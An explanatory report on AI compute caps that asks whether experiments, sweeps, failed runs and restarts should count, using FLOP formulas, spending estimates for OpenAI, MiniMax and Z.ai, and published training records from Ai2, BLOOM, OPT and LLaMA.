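# Whether exploratory experiments, failed runs and hyperparameter sweeps should count against a compute cap

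## What a compute cap limits and what a developer's compute is spent on

A compute cap is a legal or agreed limit on the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. "Compute" means those operations and, loosely, the chips that perform them. Developers do much more with their chips than train the models that the public eventually uses, so any cap needs a rule about which operations count.

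A developer might make several hundred small training runs to find out which methods work, start a large run, abandon it halfway, then start another and release the resulting model. A compute cap could apply to the last run only, to both large runs, or to everything from the first small test onwards. The choice matters a good deal because most research compute goes into something other than final training runs.

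A model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text. Post-training then adapts the model to answer questions, follow instructions or reason at length. During both stages the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints, and can resume training from any of them.

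Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A FLOP total is easy to confuse with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at that speed.

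### Two ways to count

One method starts from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains where the 6 comes from. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only those.

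Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure that Erben and colleagues report. A more detailed calculation, which includes the extra computation that long texts require, gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the formula's estimate is about 6% too low.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

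Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. It never reaches 100%, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, and Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If one assumes 40% utilisation and 67 days of training, the product is again 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (The 40% and the 67 days are illustrative values, not Meta's own.)

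Across 23 models for which developers had published enough detail, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. For a cap, the bigger difference is that a hardware count includes whatever ran on the chips, while the design formula covers only the models and tokens someone specifies, so it leaves out a failed experiment unless the developer lists it. However, Erben and colleagues point out that nobody can work out afterwards from a hardware count which technique used which operations. If a developer calculates utilisation only from the training steps it kept, the hardware count will also leave out the wasted steps.

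### What each kind of run leaves behind

A project usually begins with exploratory experiments. A researcher has an idea about, say, the architecture or the mix of training data, and trains a small model to see whether the idea helps. Often it does not. Either way, the developer has learned something but has no further use for the weights.

Scaling experiments are series of small training runs of increasing size. Researchers fit a curve to the results to predict how a much larger run will perform, and the developer uses that prediction to decide how large to make the model and how much data to train it on. Only the knowledge gained from these runs carries over to the released model, but the developer may commit its largest cluster for months based on it.

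A hyperparameter sweep is a search for good settings. Testing eight learning rates (how far each step moves the weights) with each of four batch sizes (how much data each step uses) takes 32 runs. If each run trains a model of one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, the design formula gives 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per run and about 3.8 × 10²¹ for the sweep, a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Only the chosen learning rate and batch size carry over to the released model. Sweeps on larger models use correspondingly more compute, and a laboratory may run many sweeps.

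In an ablation, the researcher removes or changes one element of a training method and measures the effect, to learn which elements contribute to the result. The weights from these runs are also not used after the experiment.

The large run comes next, and it is the first item on this list whose weights the developer means to release. Some of its compute is still lost. Erben and colleagues report that in a cluster of 100,000 chips, one fails about every 30 minutes. Training can also go wrong without a hardware fault. The developer then restarts from the last checkpoint and loses the steps since. On the cluster in the Llama example, one lost hour is about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, roughly six times the compute used in the entire sweep above. So a rule that counts every small experiment but exempts compute lost to restarts could exempt more compute than the experiments use.

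Sometimes a developer abandons a large run. If it starts afresh, it keeps only the lessons from the abandoned run. If it goes back to an earlier checkpoint and continues differently, the training before that checkpoint still contributes to the released weights, and only the abandoned run's later training is discarded. A developer can also merge several branches into one model, in which case Erben and colleagues would count the training they share once and add the compute specific to each branch.

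It is harder to decide whether to count the compute used to train unreleased models. A developer may keep a finished model for internal use but use its outputs as training data for a model it does release. The unreleased model might write practice problems, grade answers, or act as a teacher in distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. If the teacher's weights no longer change, Erben and colleagues would count the operations it performs while teaching but not those that trained it. A developer could therefore use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a teacher it never releases, and none of that would count toward the released student's total.

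Generating training data can take far more compute than training on it. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that learned from games against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and about 10¹¹ to train on the result, a ratio of about 540 to 1. Erben and colleagues would count that search, because the games depended on the model's state at that moment and would have been much less useful for training another model. They would leave out general-purpose synthetic data, which a developer can reuse elsewhere. They would therefore count computation that changes the final weights directly or makes inputs tied to the model in training, which excludes experiments that yield only knowledge.

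### Thresholds, caps and the purpose of a count

A compute cap forbids training beyond a set limit. Most existing rules about training compute are thresholds, above which training remains lawful but the developer takes on duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, the provider of a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train must notify the European Commission and assess the model's risks, among other duties. A 2023 United States executive order, since revoked, imposed reporting duties starting at 10²⁶ FLOP. Heim and Koessler describe such thresholds as an "initial filter", an easy way to find the models that deserve a closer look.

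No binding compute cap appears to be in force anywhere as of early December 2026, though the evidence is indirect. In September, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow how fast they improve their models. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that President Trump rejected a slowdown within days. Trump and six technology companies signed an accord later that month, but it does not legally compel any of them to change course, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*.

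So far, only proposals have followed. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) offers only "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation", and after the November elections Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expected the president to veto any strong bill. Support for compute limits in particular may have slipped. According to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei floated a limit on compute for capabilities research in September but now prefers to block models that reach dangerous capabilities without matching safeguards.

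This leaves anyone drafting a cap with counting rules written for thresholds, which use the count for a different purpose. A threshold uses compute as a sign of how capable one model is. If two developers train identical models, one after a thousand failed experiments and the other after none, the models are equally capable, and a regulator deciding which models to examine has no reason to treat them differently. It is therefore sensible to leave the experiments out of the count for a threshold. Erben and colleagues argue similarly for ignoring discarded branches, which they think contribute more to the general advancement of the field than to any particular model.

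If a cap is meant to slow development, the contribution experiments make to general advancement is a reason to count them. A failed experiment adds nothing to the current model's weights, but the developer learns from it what to do in the next model. Successful experiments let the developer get more capability out of each operation the cap still allows. Exempting experiments may well push developers to run more of them, since better methods would be the main way left to improve a model of fixed size.

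Some recent evidence suggests that this worry is more than theoretical. Anthropic delayed pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, but continued smaller-scale research. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged this research would make up for part of the delay, though by no means all of it. This is one company's own judgement, made before the delay ended, and it doesn't establish how much of the delay the research would offset.

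A compute threshold can also tolerate more measurement error than a cap. Erben and colleagues are not worried about mistaking a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for one of 4 × 10²⁵, because thresholds differ by factors of ten. At worst, a model gets an assessment it did not need. Under a cap, the same mistake could stop a lawful run or let a developer train a model with twice the compute the rules allow.

None of this shows that a cap should count everything. A cap on all research compute would limit safety experiments as well as capabilities experiments. Compute is also an imperfect guide to progress, whether or not a cap counts experiments. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that most current rules assume new capabilities come mainly from ever larger pre-training runs, and that events have undermined this assumption. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reviews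 several ways of slowing US developers and treats most of them as imperfect proxies for the goal of lowering risk.

The counting rule matters more under some forms of cap than others. A per-run cap limits the compute for any single training run or model, but a developer may train as many models as it likes if each stays under the limit.

A per-developer cap limits the total compute one developer uses for development in a stated period, such as a year. A hyperparameter sweep in March therefore leaves less compute for a large training run in October.

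Dean and Larsen (2026) come closest to a worked-out per-developer scheme in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They propose that each company log all its compute in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour) and move part of it away from capabilities research, in their example from 66% of the total to 20%. Because these are shares, a company that more than tripled its stock of chips could do as much capabilities research as before, unless the rule also limited the number of GPU-hours spent on it.

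For a developer with several hundred small runs and one abandoned large one, a per-run cap would apply to each run separately. The small runs would fall well under the cap, and the abandoned run would not count against the run that replaced it unless the two shared a checkpoint. A per-developer cap would apply to the total compute of all the runs, minus whatever the counting rule exempts.

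## How much compute OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai spent outside final training runs

Developers rarely disclose how they divide up their compute, so the amount a counting rule would exempt has to be estimated. The main company-level estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. It estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final training runs. Research compute includes everything a company uses to develop models, including final runs, but not the compute it uses to serve customers.

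*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) applied the same approach to MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. It put final training runs at 9.6% of R&D compute spending for OpenAI, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai.

| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Final-run share | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
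| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

(The last two columns are the published totals multiplied by the published shares.)

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of experiments as part of the cost of developing a few individual models. The newer estimates start from a company's total compute spending and subtract the cost of the final runs.

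### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch took OpenAI's spending from reports in The Information and The New York Times: $3 billion on compute for training models, $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion on compute for research. The $1 billion was amortised, meaning it was one year's portion of a larger cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years and so doubled it to $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research, so Epoch added training and research compute to get $5 billion.

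The conclusion does not depend much on the two-year assumption. With four years, research compute would be $7 billion and the final-run share would fall to about 7%. If OpenAI spent only $1 billion on research that year, the total would be $4 billion and the share 12%.

The reports are a weaker point, since they rest on documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024 and their figures for the last quarter are projections. Epoch's rough checks give them some support. OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and its reported heavy losses fit with compute spending of roughly $6 billion. Epoch also finds the $1.8 billion for inference plausible, because it implies a margin of about 50% on serving customers.

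For the final runs, Epoch looked at models that OpenAI released or announced between roughly the second quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. The largest was GPT-4.5. Epoch had better evidence about the cluster and the length of the run than about the number of operations, so it calculated the cost directly from chip-hours. Its ranges, each running from the 10th to the 90th percentile, were 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints give:

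63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

GPT-4.5 therefore accounts for about four-fifths of OpenAI's final-run spending, so the 9.6% depends largely on the estimate for that one model. GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion, or 24% of research compute, if all three inputs were at their high values, and $130 million if all three were at their low values. Epoch AI's own figures for the model also vary. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses $200 million for its pre-training as an illustration, but in a note to the same article Epoch AI expects GPT-4.5's training cost to be slightly below the roughly $500 million for xAI's Grok 4.

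Epoch estimated the operations used for OpenAI's other models and converted them to dollars. Some of the estimates are very wide: 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP for Sora Turbo, a video model, and 1% to 30% of the base models' compute for the post-training of OpenAI's reasoning models. But at 30% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, even 10²⁶ FLOP costs only about $190 million, which would add less than four percentage points to final runs' share of spending. It is hard to find plausible inputs that would make final runs the larger part of OpenAI's spending in 2024, though their true share could easily be half or twice the published one.

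### The method for MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax and Z.ai both listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in early January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts, so Denain and Wu could take research-compute spending from listing documents instead of press reports. Both companies also publish most of their models, which makes it possible to estimate the compute used in the final runs.

Spending on a model comes before its release, so Denain and Wu compared each company's spending with the models it released in a period starting one quarter later. For MiniMax, they compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with models released in 2025. For Z.ai, they compared spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with models released from October 2024 to September 2025. Each model's total includes pre-training and post-training. When a company released both a base model and an adapted version, they counted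 the shared training once.

The next step turns operations into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The division gives the number of chip-hours, since an hour has 3,600 seconds. Denain and Wu assumed that the companies used Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 (9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) but slower memory and slower links to other chips. For one model, MiniMax-M2, they used a higher peak speed because MiniMax trained it in a less precise number format that the chip processes faster.

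A run of 10²⁴ FLOP at 25% utilisation needs about 1.1 million chip-hours, which cost about $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. The same run costs $5.6 million at 15% utilisation and $3 per chip-hour, and $1.2 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 per chip-hour.

Denain and Wu used these wider values, 15% to 35% and $1.50 to $3, as the 10th and 90th percentiles of their inputs. They assumed lower utilisation for reinforcement learning because generating text uses a chip less efficiently than training does. In this kind of post-training, the model generates many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Their article puts utilisation for reinforcement learning at 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. The geometric midpoints of these ranges differ by a factor of about three, and so would the estimated cost of a given amount of reinforcement learning.

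A Monte Carlo simulation estimated how this uncertainty affects the total cost. Each of its 50,000 iterations drew random values for utilisation and price, and for the FLOP of any model whose developer had not published enough detail, then calculated the total. The spread of the results gives an uncertainty interval. Each iteration applied a single price and a single utilisation level to all of a company's models, on the reasoning that these depend mostly on market conditions. This widens the interval, because an error in one model's price cannot cancel an error in another's.

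The simulation covers uncertainty about the final runs. The accounts on the other side of the ratio have problems of their own:

- Epoch AI has also published a breakdown of spending at several AI companies, which puts MiniMax's research compute at $142 million for the first three quarters of 2025. Denain and Wu have $141 million for those quarters plus the last one of 2024. Both figures come from the listing documents and they can't both be right if they measure the same thing. If the fourth quarter cost as much as the average of the other three, the total would be $189 million and MiniMax's final-run share would be 17%.

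- Z.ai's figure covers fees paid to outside compute providers. The company also owns and leases some equipment, whose cost it does not report separately for research. Any spending on that equipment would push its final-run share below 12.3%, though Denain and Wu think that Z.ai relied mainly on outside providers.

Fast growth also makes matching models to spending less reliable. In Epoch's breakdown, Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute in the first half of 2025. If the $216 million is based on the same definition, only about $33 million of it was spent in the second half of 2024, so moving the period by one quarter could change the result a lot.

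Growth also lowers the final-run share of a year's spending, regardless of how much experimentation a model needs. Suppose every model requires as much compute for experiments as for its final run, the experiments happen a year earlier, and each year's models use four times as much compute as the previous year's. Each year, the company then uses one unit of compute on final runs and four on experiments for the next generation. Final runs make up 20% of that year's spending, although they account for 50% of the compute for each model. Matching with a lag of one quarter would correct only part of this.

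### How far MiniMax's share depends on one video model

Denain and Wu describe the error bars on all three shares as wide. In the text, they quantify the uncertainty only for MiniMax, where most of it comes from one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. MiniMax has not published enough about the model for a precise estimate. Denain and Wu give a median estimate of $18 million for its training cost, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million.

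They consider $18 million reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and companies tend to spend more on training models that matter commercially. This is a fair plausibility check, but revenue is little help in deciding whether the right figure is $10 million or $40 million.

Without the Hailuo family, final runs' share of MiniMax's spending falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. If MiniMax's other final runs stay at their median, moving Hailuo 02 from the bottom of its interval to the top raises the share from about 16% to about 48%, which is only just a minority of spending.

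The 12.2% figure is too low for MiniMax's other models. Denain and Wu excluded Hailuo's final training run from the calculation but left its experiments in the company's total, because the accounts do not list them separately. If Hailuo's share of research compute matched its share of revenue, the figure for the other models would be about 18%.

Denain and Wu describe Hailuo 02's $18 million as about 40% of MiniMax's training compute for 2025, but it is more than half of the $32 million that a 22.6% share implies. This is not necessarily an error, because medians from a simulation need not add up and the 40% may refer to operations rather than dollars. The discrepancy is still a reason not to treat 22.6% as accurate to a tenth of a percentage point.

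### What the remainder contains

Epoch calculates the remainder by subtracting the compute used for released models' final runs from everything the company classed as research compute. Denain and Wu say it includes experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The remainder also includes chips the company paid for that sat idle between jobs, and time lost to failed jobs and debugging.

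Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* presents the OpenAI estimate under the heading "Most of OpenAI’s 2024 compute went to experiments", which the calculation does not establish. If half of OpenAI's research compute outside final training runs went to synthetic data and unreleased models, experiments would account for about $2.3 billion, or 45% of research compute and a third of all its compute including inference. None of the three companies has published a breakdown that would show whether half is too high or too low.

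The distinction matters for a counting rule because synthetic data, unlike an ablation, goes into the released model's training. Epoch's article on GPT-5 leaves open whether training a larger model to generate such data should count towards the smaller model's compute. Erben and colleagues would exclude it. A large unreleased model may have gone through exactly the same training as a released one, and its compute falls into the remainder only because the developer later made a commercial decision not to release it.

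Denain and Wu also don't count training a model as a final run if the company made the model for particular customers and never released it publicly, although a regulator might well treat such a model as released. They expect the effect to be small, since these models probably needed only a little extra training on top of public ones.

### From dollars to operations

The shares above are shares of spending, but a compute cap in FLOP limits operations. A final training run usually keeps its chips busier than small experiments do, because engineers work hard to make it efficient, while experiments involve waiting, crashes and debugging. A dollar therefore probably buys more operations in a final run than in experiments, which would make final runs a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

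Let s be the final-run share of spending, and let k be the number of times by which utilisation in final runs exceeds utilisation in other work. If chips cost the same per hour and have the same peak speed in both, then:

final-run share of operations = s × k ÷ (s × k + 1 − s)

With 10% of spending and twice the utilisation, this is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%. With three times the utilisation it is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. The same formula gives the following for the three companies:

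| Company | Share of spending | Share of FLOP at twice the utilisation | Share of FLOP at three times | Ratio at which final runs reach half of FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 18% | 24% | 9.4 |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 37% | 47% | 3.4 |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 22% | 30% | 7.1 |

For OpenAI and Z.ai, final runs remain a minority of operations unless the difference in utilisation is very large. The result for MiniMax is much less certain, especially since final runs' share of its spending might be nearer 16% or 48%.

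Denain and Wu warn that utilisation differs but give no figure, and the factors of two and three are illustrations. The ratio might also be lower than two in some cases. Reinforcement learning has low utilisation even in a final run, so the final run of a model trained with a lot of it might not be much more efficient than the experiments before it.

OpenAI's remainder of $4.5 billion would buy about 2.3 billion chip-hours at $2 each. If the chips were all H100s working at 15% utilisation, they performed about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 32 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The $480 million for final runs, at 30% utilisation, comes to about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. These totals could be wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction, but they suggest that whether a cap counts the remainder would matter more for OpenAI than most errors in measuring the final runs.

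How much each kind of work counts against a cap also depends on the cap's unit. Under a limit in GPU-hours, such as the one Dean and Larsen propose, an idle hour counts as much as a busy one. If the price per hour is the same for all work, shares of GPU-hours equal shares of spending, and the final-run share stays near 10%. Under a limit in FLOP, inefficient experiments would account for a smaller share of compute than of spending.

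### Whether followers need fewer experiments

A company at the frontier has to run experiments to find out which methods work at scale. A company some way behind might learn much of this by reading publications, hearing rumours, hiring people, studying how a competitor's model behaves, or training on that model's output. Sometimes it may be enough to know that something is possible. The catch-up hypothesis is that followers therefore need fewer experiments and use a larger share of their research compute for final runs. If it is right, a cap on all research compute would leave a follower with a larger share of its allowance for final runs than a leader would have.

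Denain and Wu find that MiniMax fits the prediction, with 22.6% against OpenAI's 9.6%. They add that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude, which would be one way of learning from the frontier. Z.ai does not clearly fit, as its 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share. Z.ai may have learned from Claude too, since the testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. But a model could pick that up from AI-generated text on the web, and Denain and Wu give this evidence little weight.

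MiniMax's support for the hypothesis looks weaker once Hailuo, its video generator, is taken into account. Without the video models, MiniMax's share is 12.2%, almost the same as Z.ai's, or perhaps 18% after adjusting for experiments on Hailuo. Most of MiniMax's difference from OpenAI therefore comes from Hailuo, and exchanges with Claude, which produces text, probably would not have saved many experiments on a video generator.

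Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers more broadly whether companies with a tenth of the compute can keep up. There is some evidence that copying works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. The team's version scored 80% on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several competitors followed within months, sometimes with several times less training compute.

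However, the article points out that MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying has not removed the need for experiments. Leading companies also learn from smaller ones by reading their papers and hiring their researchers. These are sensible objections, but the spending comparison is not new evidence. It uses the same remainder, which includes synthetic data and unreleased models, and it shows only that followers still have large costs outside final runs, which might have been larger if they had nothing to copy.

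I think a deeper difficulty is that a ratio is a poor test of the hypothesis.

A company that learns from frontier developers could skip many experiments and still spend the same share of its compute on final runs, if its final runs were smaller too. Outside final runs, Z.ai spent about 1/24 as much compute as OpenAI, and MiniMax about 1/40. They may have spent less because they learned from frontier developers, or because they had less money and built weaker models.

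Three companies are too few to separate these explanations. OpenAI's figures are for 2024 and the others' are mostly for 2025, when reasoning models had changed what developers experimented on. The companies also differ in size, products and accounting. Denain and Wu conclude that the evidence is not strong in either direction.

### Disclosures since the three estimates

Later sources give better figures for total research compute but not for final runs. Epoch's article on GPT-5 put OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2025 at about $9 billion, and argued that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Together these suggest that the share OpenAI spent on final runs may have fallen in 2025, although Epoch did not calculate it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference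 that year, and cites the earlier work for the final-run share.

Denain and Wu hoped that stock market listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would provide better data. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or 66% of the total, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

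That total can't substitute for a final-run share because it combines final runs with experiments and includes internal use, which might be anything from writing research code to office work. Anthropic also treats its compute as one shared resource and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. Its compute spending is growing fast enough to make the timing problem serious too. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts that spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

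OpenAI has confidentially filed to go public, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that it will not do so this year. The recent entries in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the latest dated 24 November 2026, include no new estimate of the share of compute any company used for final training runs.

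## What published training records show about restarts, failed runs and sweeps

Company accounts show how much compute went to work other than final training runs, but do not break it down. A few developers that release their models with the data and code have also published records of their training runs. The most detailed recent record comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory that develops the Olmo language models.

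*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that Ai2 used 8.34 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips to build Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Final runs took 1.49 million of those hours, or 17.8%. The other 82.2% went to development, meaning hyperparameter searches, failed runs, ablations and experiments with the mix of training data.

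| Stage | Final runs (thousand GPU-hours) | Development (thousand GPU-hours) | Development hours per final-run hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1,285 | 2,790 | 2.2 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62 | 2,419 | 39 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21 | 278 | 13 |
| Preference tuning | 2 | 65 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning | 115 | 1,297 | 11 |
| All stages | 1,485 | 6,850 | 4.6 |

(Mid-training continues pre-training on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text. In supervised fine-tuning the model imitates example answers, and in preference tuning it learns from pairs of better and worse ones.)

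Pre-training needed the least development per hour of final training, but it took more development hours than any other stage. Pre-training and mid-training together account for three-quarters of all development hours. The ratio of development to final training is so high for mid-training because the final runs are short and Ai2 tried many data recipes before settling on one.

Morrison and colleagues point out that 82.2% falls within the range that Denain and Wu's estimates imply for three companies. This is weaker support than it looks, because the companies' figures include synthetic data generation, whereas Ai2's 8.34 million hours exclude another 4.9 million that it spent generating such data on a different type of chip, AMD's MI250X. Hours on the two chips are not directly comparable, but if each MI250X hour counted as a third of an H100 hour, roughly in line with the power each draws,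 final runs would make up about 15% of Ai2's total.

Ai2 also published a record for its earlier models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) counted 813 development runs, which took 680,000 GPU-hours and 459 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity. Final training took 913 MWh, so development used half as much energy as final training, or a third of the total. The 2026 paper restates this as about 50% of total compute, and so understates how much the share grew. Development's share of total GPU-hours rose from about 41% to 82%.

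Older records from other developers are less detailed. BLOOM is a language model that an international group of researchers trained on a French public supercomputer. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2022) attributes about 37% of the project's emissions to final training and the rest to intermediate runs and evaluation. It also cites an estimate by the developers of Meta's OPT-175B that experiments roughly doubled that model's footprint.

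*LLaMA* (2023) estimates that all development of Meta's next family of models used 2,638 MWh, based on running 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips for about five months. The final runs of the four models used about 777 MWh.

| Models | Unit | Final training | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (2022) | Emissions | about 50% | about 50% |
| BLOOM (2022) | Emissions | 37% | 63% |
| LLaMA (2023) | Energy | 29% | 71% |
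| OLMo series (2025) | Energy | 67% | 33% |
| Olmo 3 (2026) | GPU-hours | 18% | 82% |

Much of the variation probably comes from differences in what each team counted. The LLaMA total covers everything the cluster did over the whole period, while BLOOM's includes evaluation, which is not training. None of these records reports failed runs separately, so finding out how much compute they used requires accounts of individual runs.

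### What a crash costs

A large training run spreads each step over thousands of chips, and every chip has to finish its part before the next step can begin. One failed chip therefore usually stops the whole job and forces a restart.

Suppose the developer saves a checkpoint every K steps. A crash is equally likely at any point between two checkpoints, so on average it wipes out half the interval. With f crashes, the expected loss is:

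lost steps ≈ f × K ÷ 2

The OPT-175B training run gives a realistic value for f. Zhang, Roller and colleagues trained the model on 992 A100 chips and released a logbook of the problems they met (*OPT*, 2022). Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and, by their estimate, more than 70 automatic ones, or about 105 in total. The run was scheduled for 300 billion tokens at 2 million tokens per step, or 150,000 steps. At the top speed they report, 147 trillion FLOP/s per chip, each step takes about 14 seconds.

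If the team had saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, or about once an hour, the expected loss would be 105 × 125 ≈ 13,000 steps, around 9% of the schedule. (The interval is an assumption. Saving twice as often would halve the loss.)

BLOOM's training run lost much less to failures. Its developers had one or two chip failures a week and saved a checkpoint every three hours, so the average failure erased an hour and a half of training. These losses came to between 0.9% and 1.8% of the week.

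Larger clusters fail more often because they have more parts that can break. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, and Tom's Hardware reports 466 interruptions in a 54-day period, 419 of them unexpected, or about one every three hours. With hourly checkpoints, each unexpected failure would have wiped out half an hour of training on average, for a total of around 210 hours, or 16% of the period. But Meta reported productive training for more than 90% of the time, so even if repeated steps were the only source of lost time, its checkpoints could not have been more than about 37 minutes apart.

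Saving a checkpoint every ten minutes reduces the loss to about 35 hours, or 2.7%. At the 2.4 × 10²² FLOP per hour used earlier for this cluster, that is 8 × 10²³ FLOP.

Developers can't eliminate the work lost in restarts by saving checkpoints constantly, because saving also takes time. When Ai2 trained OLMo 2 7B, the chips did almost no training while the system wrote a checkpoint. Morrison and colleagues found in 2025 that the average power draw of a chip fell from over 600 watts to just over 100 during these saves.

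The formula covers crashes, which happen at random, but not the other common reason for a restart, when the hardware works but the training goes wrong. During the OPT run, the loss (the model's prediction error) sometimes rose sharply and did not come back down. Zhang and colleagues then returned to a checkpoint from before the rise, lowered the learning rate and resumed training. They chose restart points by checking that certain internal values still looked healthy, so they sometimes had reason to skip the latest checkpoint. The work lost in such a rollback can be many times K.

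Reinforcement-learning runs can also lose training time. The last runs for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about five days, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports at least a day of training time lost to instability. Relative to the length of the stage, that is far more than BLOOM lost to broken chips.

### How the choice of measurement counts the lost steps

The design formula includes only the tokens the finished model has learned from, so steps repeated after a crash add nothing to it. For OPT-175B on its 300-billion-token schedule it gives:

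6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

A hardware count that includes the repeated work adds the 13,000 lost steps, at 2.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each, and comes to about 3.43 × 10²³ FLOP. Under a cap of 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, the run would be lawful by the first method but not by the second. The drafters' choice of formula would therefore determine whether restarts count, even if they never discussed it.

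Hardware-based counts also differ from one another. At the top speed reported for OPT, 150,000 steps would take about 25 days, but the team was dealing with failures over two months. Some of the remaining time went on repeating steps, and some on diagnosing faults, waiting for machines and running below top speed. Multiplying the full two months by top speed would give about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, more than double the design figure, but most of the excess would be operations that the chips never performed.

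A reported training time may already exclude interruptions. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models trained on a Spanish supercomputer, gives "effective" pre-training times of 36 and 49 days for its two smaller models and notes that hardware failures made the real times slightly longer. A regulator who used the effective times in the hardware formula would unknowingly exclude restarts.

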